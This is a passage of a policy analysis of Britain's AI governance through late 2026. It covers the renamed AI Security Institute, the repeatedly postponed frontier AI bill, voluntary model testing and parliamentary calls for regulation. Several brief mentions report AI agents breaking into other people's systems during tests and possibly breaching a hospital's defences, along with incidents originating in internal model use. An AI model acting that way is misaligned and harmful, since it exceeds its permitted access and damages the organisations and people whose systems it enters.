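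Kyle did not follow the Trump administration on everything. The Americans reportedly wanted existential risk kept out of the Paris statement, yet three days after the summit he warned of catastrophe if people lost control of AI. Meyer wrote that Britain seemed to be "falling into lockstep" with Trump, but he also assumed that the institute was giving up work on loss of control.

The American institute's later history also shows the difference. A week after Munich, Fortune was discussing whether the institute might be gutted. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration was considering that name in May, with largely the same responsibilities. In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, chose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead, which Carvao (2025) read as a turn from long-term risk towards speed and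 competitiveness. Lutnick said it would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to techyes' *Trump ai safety institute name mission change*.

Using the word "demonstrable" comes close to accepting the science-fiction charge, because it gives officials a reason to set aside dangers that nobody has yet observed. Kyle's letter and statement did not make that distinction. Britain renamed its institute four months before the United States did, so he cannot have been copying Lutnick. He may have anticipated what Washington would tolerate and chosen a name that made cooperation between the two institutes easier to defend. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the change as part of a British turn towards American priorities, but it infers this from the sequence of events,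 as other commentators did.

### Growth and crime at home

A domestic explanation would predict language about jobs and public safety, and there was plenty of it. Officials put growth in the title of the press release and tied the change to the Plan for Change, Labour's list of goals for the parliament, and to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government had published the month before. Kyle argued that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it, so security and growth went together. The Home Office partnership and the work on child abuse images gave voters a reason to value an institute that most of them had probably never heard of.

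This explains how the government presented the new name better than why it chose it. Sunak had also argued in 2023 that safety would help Britain gain from AI, and he saw no need to avoid the word. Kyle could have launched the criminal misuse team and signed the agreement with Anthropic under the old name. A government speaking mainly to British voters would have had little reason to announce the change at a security conference in Germany.

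### A more accurate name

The government said the new name described the work the institute was already doing. Kyle told Parliament in the written statement that the change "better reflects the team's essential remit", and Hogarth said the focus had been on security "from the start". In an interview clip credited to Brooksl, Kyle said that in his six or seven months in the job he had seen the institute's work on chemical, biological and radiological dangers in new models, and that he was changing its name because "I want to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing".

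The research looks much the same before and after February 2025, as it should if this is right. Hogarth's advisers in 2023 already included the head of GCHQ. Bias is not the stated subject of any post that the AI Security Institute lists between February 2024 and the renaming, while many of the posts concern dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

But Kyle overstated the continuity when he said the team had "always" focused on these priorities. The founding paper covered bias, and staff had demonstrated a model's class bias to ministers at Bletchley. Meyer pointed out that the institute had also invited grant applications on AI that might reinforce social biases in transport or emergency services. The new name suits weapons and cyber-attacks, but "safety" is at least as good a word for the danger that a model will escape its operators' control.

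Accuracy also doesn't explain the timing. The old name was just as inaccurate when Kyle took office in July 2024, but he kept it for seven months. Donald Trump's return is the best available explanation for why Kyle dropped the name in February 2025 and for the sentence about free speech. The institute's existing priorities explain what he kept. Dated drafts of the announcement would test this. If officials had proposed "security" before the November 2024 American election, the case for Trump's influence would be much weaker, and Kyle's claim that he was simply being honest about the work would be easier to believe.

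## Why the frontier AI bill has not appeared

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and, in the same sentence, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament made creating such images an offence in 2025. By early December 2026, ministers had not introduced a bill to regulate the AI companies.

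Their language had softened within weeks of the election. In the King's Speech that July, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament, they promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on developers of the most powerful models. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) quotes both texts and calls the later one "somewhat more tentative". The new wording also made a bill easier to postpone, because it did not commit ministers to introducing one.

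### The short bill

Ministers first planned a narrow bill. According to Tech Monitor, it would have required companies that built large language models to submit them to the AI Security Institute for evaluation. The institute was already testing models under the voluntary agreement from Bletchley, but Matt Clifford had told MPs that companies could walk away from that agreement.

The short bill would have satisfied few of the critics of 2023. Nick Clegg wanted governments to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and the bill did the reverse. Campaigners typically cited cases involving welfare and hiring software, which it would not have covered. It came closest to the compulsory safety tests that the Lords committee had recommended in February 2024. But a duty to hand over a model does not give ministers the power to stop its release, so if the institute had found something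 alarming, they might still have had to rely on the developer's judgement.

### Two postponements in 2025

In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had planned to publish the bill before Christmas but had delayed it until at least the summer. The government wanted to stay in step with Donald Trump's administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute the same month. Trump's influence on the bill is easier to establish than his influence on the name. People in Kyle's own party gave it as a reason for the delay, whereas outsiders have to infer his influence on the name from its timing and wording.

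In June the *Guardian* reported a longer delay. Kyle now intended to introduce a wider bill covering both safety and copyright, which would have to wait for the next King's Speech, possibly in May 2026. A government source told the paper that the wider bill offered a way to settle the copyright dispute, and that serious work on it would start after Parliament had passed the government's data bill. Tech Monitor, summarising the report, again attributed the original bill's delay to alignment with the United States and the fear of deterring companies.

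Copyright mattered then because ministers were in a standoff with the House of Lords over it. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush had backed campaigns against letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. Ministers gave peers a reason to pass the data bill by offering to settle the question in a later AI bill and to set up a cross-party group in the meantime. The offer also tied a testing duty, which leading companies were already meeting voluntarily, to a dispute that artists and AI companies had failed to settle for more than a year.

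Voters do not seem to have been the obstacle. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% of respondents thought the government should have the power to halt AI products that posed severe risks, though few people would say no to a question worded that way.

### The King's Speech of May 2026

The wider bill did not appear either. In October 2025 Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI*, a profile of Kanishka Narayan, a former technology investor who had just become AI minister, still described it as forthcoming. But in a written answer that September, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, Narayan said that the government wanted expert regulators to control most AI systems at the point of use. This was close to what Clegg told the BBC in 2023, though the word "most" did not rule out a law on frontier AI.

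The King's Speech on 13 May 2026 announced bills on cyber security, health data, police reform and digital identity, among others, but none on AI. The government gave no reason for this delay, as governments do not use the speech to explain omissions. Jones thought the government was spreading its digital rules across many laws. Keir Starmer was also fighting to remain prime minister that week, and he resigned in the summer. While his job was at risk, he had little to gain from a bill that set artists against technology companies.

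Three weeks later the Lords debated whether there was a case for an AI bill covering every sector. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who had twice introduced his own AI bill, opened the debate by saying that there was (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### What held the bill back

Copyright is the weakest of the reported reasons. It explains the decision in June 2025 to widen the bill, and perhaps some of the delay that followed. But the data bill became law that month, which removed the stated obstacle to starting work, and no AI bill had appeared eleven months later. Ministers could also have returned to the short bill at any time and left copyright for later.

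The government's wish to please Washington is hard to separate from its wish for investment, including in data centres. Nearly all the companies that the short bill would have covered were American, so either motive alone would have led ministers to shelve it. But growth was the steadier concern. Labour published its AI Opportunities Action Plan before Trump returned to office, and in July 2026 Narayan was still telling the Commons Business and Trade Committee that "the bulk of our focus has been on driving adoption and diffusion", by which he meant getting people and businesses across the country to use AI.

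It is less clear that a testing law would have driven companies away. OpenAI pulled out of a planned data centre in 2026, citing regulation and energy costs, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Britain had no law on frontier models, so OpenAI must have meant other regulation, and Narayan rejected the complaint. In February 2026 a Meta executive, Rob Sherman, told a parliamentary committee that the British strategy was "a really thoughtful and sensible approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Companies naturally like a government that asks for their cooperation and cannot compel it, so Sherman's praise is weak evidence of how they would have received a law.

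The ministers responsible for the bill did not treat extreme risks as remote, which suggests that the science-fiction charge did not stop it. Kyle came closest to doing so in his Munich speech, where he rejected "the doomsayers" but also said that the institute's research showed the risks were clear. Narayan told a meeting of researchers in late 2024 that people who cared about catastrophic risks and more immediate ones should discuss them "in a 'yes, and' way". The government also kept funding the institute to study the danger, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought the danger imaginary.

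Ministers had certainly heard the charge, in a form that suited a government worried about growth. Woollacott's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* reports a complaint by Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation that Britain had taken "an expedient but misguided path" by emphasising existential risk when it could have promoted useful AI. Such arguments may have made the bill seem less pressing, and a source briefing a newspaper would not necessarily admit it. But the reported reasons do not include them and are sufficient without them, since a minister could believe every warning about AI and still put off a law that he thought would reduce investment in Britain.

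### When voluntary access failed

By the summer of 2026 ministers also defended the delay on the practical ground that the institute could already test models before release. In August Narayan told Reuters that he would look at regulation if it became the better way to ensure public safety, but that he did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*. He called Britain's access "really, really unique", shared only with the United States.

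Britain's access to American models had already become less secure. In July Liam Byrne, chairman of the Business and Trade Committee, told Narayan that Washington had delayed British access to some advanced models. In September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which the institute said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Narayan lobbied to reverse the restriction, and by 12 October he had announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

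Clifford had been right that a voluntary arrangement could collapse overnight, but he had imagined the companies walking away, and this time the request reportedly came from their government. A British statute probably would not have prevented this. Parliament can forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but a company under pressure at home to hold a model back can choose not to offer it in Britain, and the institute's staff would still not have seen it.

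The episode weakened the case for staying aligned with Washington, since Britain had put off its bill partly for that purpose and then lost access anyway, but it did not end the alignment. On 22 September, during the dispute, Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, was due to announce a partnership with the United States on AI in defence, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. In October, a reporter asked whether British safeguards were futile without the Americans, who wanted companies to regulate themselves. Narayan replied "where aligned, good" and said Britain would go further where public safety required it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*.

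### Parliament asks for more

Burnham had said little about AI before he took office on 20 July. He broke up the technology department, moved most of its work into an enlarged business department, and promoted Narayan to attend cabinet, the first AI minister to do so. He later admitted he "had to be persuaded" to make that appointment, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*.

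On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban developing, deploying or operating AI far more capable than humans. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and to seek an international agreement through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The campaign group ControlAI published the letter. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and politicians as far apart as John McDonnell and Zac Goldsmith.

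The government said that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had used a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a law, and bills that start this way rarely pass without the government's help. Even if this one passed, it would bind few of the companies that might build such a system, because most of them train their models abroad. The signatories seem to have understood this, which is why they also wanted a treaty. It is striking how many experienced politicians signed a letter about a machine that does not exist, given that Sarah Kuszynski had advised policymakers in 2023 to leave the subject to philosophers.

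Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, which published its own proposals, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, on 14 September 2026. The report is mostly about present harms. The committee had heard about sexualised deepfakes, prisoner profiling that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, software that flagged workers for discipline without good cause, and facial recognition in public places. It objected that technology companies could pass legal responsibility to the organisations using their systems, even though those organisations were often less powerful and worse placed to prevent harm.

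The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted one AI bill for the whole economy, with heavier duties for riskier systems and a single regulator to enforce it. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026), the committee recommended banning certain uses, such as subliminal techniques and inferring people's emotions, and also the development of very powerful systems such as superintelligence, with the details to be settled after a public consultation. The civil-society groups at Bletchley had argued that laws against present harms would prepare society for future ones, and Sobel's committee proposed to deal with both in the same act.

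Some regulators were less convinced that they needed new legislation. The Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", and several regulators said that they lacked resources more than powers. This supports what Emran Mian told MPs about the Information Commissioner in 2023, when he had no assessment to show them. But their evidence concerns harm from AI in use. As the committee pointed out in its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, regulators could not test a system before its release or block the release of a dangerous one.

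The companies had also changed their position. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on the largest developers, with independent assessments and conditions under which development should slow or stop. TechRadar's *Britain's lawmakers have started calling for AI regulation* notes that rich companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than their rivals, a long-standing worry about regulatory capture. Whatever OpenAI's motive, its public call for rules stricter than a British testing law makes it harder to argue that such a law would drive it away.

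### Copyright as a ban on superintelligence

At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country did not have the energy or data centres to build it, and that under copyright law it was "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" of the usual design. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

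Lawyers disagreed with the minister, Narayan. John Buyers of the firm CMS said he was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model on material it owns or has licensed, and if it copies something without permission, the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the owner. Buyers thought Narayan was really describing the cost of licensing enough text. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the closest the English courts have come to deciding the question. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that Stability had done the training in Britain.

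The Getty case also shows why copyright is a poor safety measure. It does little about models that companies train abroad and offer to British users, and the models that alarmed MPs in 2026 were of that kind. It also does not distinguish between safe and dangerous systems, since a developer with the right licences could lawfully build a system it could not control. Labour itself had consulted on loosening the copyright law that Narayan was now relying on. His point about infrastructure was just as awkward, because in July he had told MPs that Britain needed much more computing power and that he had negotiated for 100,000 specialised AI chips.

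A better argument behind this was that a British law on training would apply to almost nobody if, as Clegg said in the same year, nobody trains frontier models in Britain. That is a reason to legislate instead on which models companies may offer in Britain, and on what evidence.

### Inspectors without a right of entry

On 12 October Narayan (2026) gave his first speech as a minister attending cabinet, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, but he would not "look to law alone".

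The comparison weakens his argument. Britain had laws without inspectors before 1833, and the act of Parliament that created the inspectors' jobs that year also gave them the right to enter a mill. In 2026 the institute had more than a hundred technical experts, but they could examine a company's model only if the company agreed.

Narayan spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and told developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. He also said his department would look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses, in connection with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords.

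ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the announcement. She pointed out that incident reporting, its most modest idea, was only under consideration, and might apply to the hospitals and utilities that suffered an attack but not to the AI companies. Her criticism was fair, because a hospital that reports a breach of its records may not know that an AI agent was responsible, and the company whose agent it was is better placed to know.

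### Guardrails for growth

The day after that speech, the renamed Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still under Byrne, heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic describe the safety concerns that had led them to leave. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The developers said they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that each set its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether it had met it.

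The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. Nobody has defined which harms, and how much risk, are unacceptable.
2. Testers have no legal right of access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally are insufficient.
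5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. Nobody has to report AI incidents and near misses.
7. No authority can restrict or halt a dangerous system.
8. Safeguards are weak for models that nobody can recall once they are out.
9. Liability is unclear, and so are victims' routes to redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The short bill of 2024 would have closed the gap on access and little else. It would not have covered companies' internal use of models, where several of the summer's incidents began. A requirement to test models before release would have missed agents that broke into other people's systems during the tests. By postponing the bill, ministers avoided passing a law that would soon have looked too narrow, but extending an existing law is usually easier than passing a new one.

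The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. It also wanted a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause risky training, prohibit a system's release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The separation makes sense because scientists who depend on a company's cooperation are badly placed to punish it.

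A British regulator could not easily pause a training run in California, however. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms beyond Britain's jurisdiction, and that people can download many of the Chinese ones. It proposed an international convention and asked ministers to publish their aims for the G20 within three months, but insisted that seeking a treaty must not delay safeguards at home.

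The committee also argued that growth, which ministers had treated as a reason not to legislate, was a reason to do so. Using OECD estimates, it calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but only if people trusted the technology enough to use it, and it thought recent incidents had damaged that trust. Kyle had made the same connection between trust and growth in Munich while his government was putting off the bill. The committee's summary gives no figure for how much of the £400 billion depends on legislation.

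### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

In his evidence to the Liaison Committee on 30 November, Burnham warned of a "tipping point" and credited Rishi Sunak with founding the institute, which he called "a global asset" (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

He proposed four principles. People must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. The technology should serve the public good, with the most capable tools kept away from people who would misuse them. He wants the G20's leaders to agree to these principles as a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027.

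At home he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It toughens the security rules for essential services such as health and energy, extends them to data centres and IT providers, and requires those organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It contains no rules for developers of AI models. It also did not cover government services, despite the recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and ministers offered an amendment promising to review whether it should. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences.

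Burnham's principles address some of the gaps Byrne's committee had listed, notably independent checks and incident reporting. They do not include a power to stop a dangerous system, and an international compact would not give British officials that power unless Parliament legislated.

Commentators were struck by how far Burnham had moved. The *Financial Times* recalled that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought he might deserve credit for changing his mind, but that "it reflects poorly on him that it has taken this long". The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collects these reactions. Burnham said that waiting for the Manchester summit would be too late, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, and that the King would hold a session on principles for AI on Friday 4 December.

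Like Sunak in 2023, Burnham warned of a danger, relied on the institute, planned a summit and announced no law on developers. But Sunak thought loss of control very unlikely, whereas Burnham thought the world was close to it. Burnham plainly rejects the science-fiction charge and has not announced a bill either, which is the best evidence that the charge is not what has kept the bill from appearing. However, he had held that view in public for only a few days, and the cabinet committee may yet produce a bill.

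| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds, or would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes | Law | People who make them |
| Copyright rules on training | Law | Developers who train models in Britain |
| The institute's tests of frontier models | Voluntary | Nobody |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Government bill before Parliament | Essential services, data centres and IT providers |
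| Artificial Superintelligence Bill | Backbench bill without government support | Anyone developing or running superintelligence |
| AI bill for the whole economy, with a single regulator | Recommended by the human rights committee | Developers and users, according to risk |
| AI Safety and Security Bill | Recommended by the business committee | Developers of high-risk systems |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Burnham for November 2027 | Not yet settled |
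| Frontier bill | Promised by Labour in 2024, never introduced | Developers of the most powerful models |
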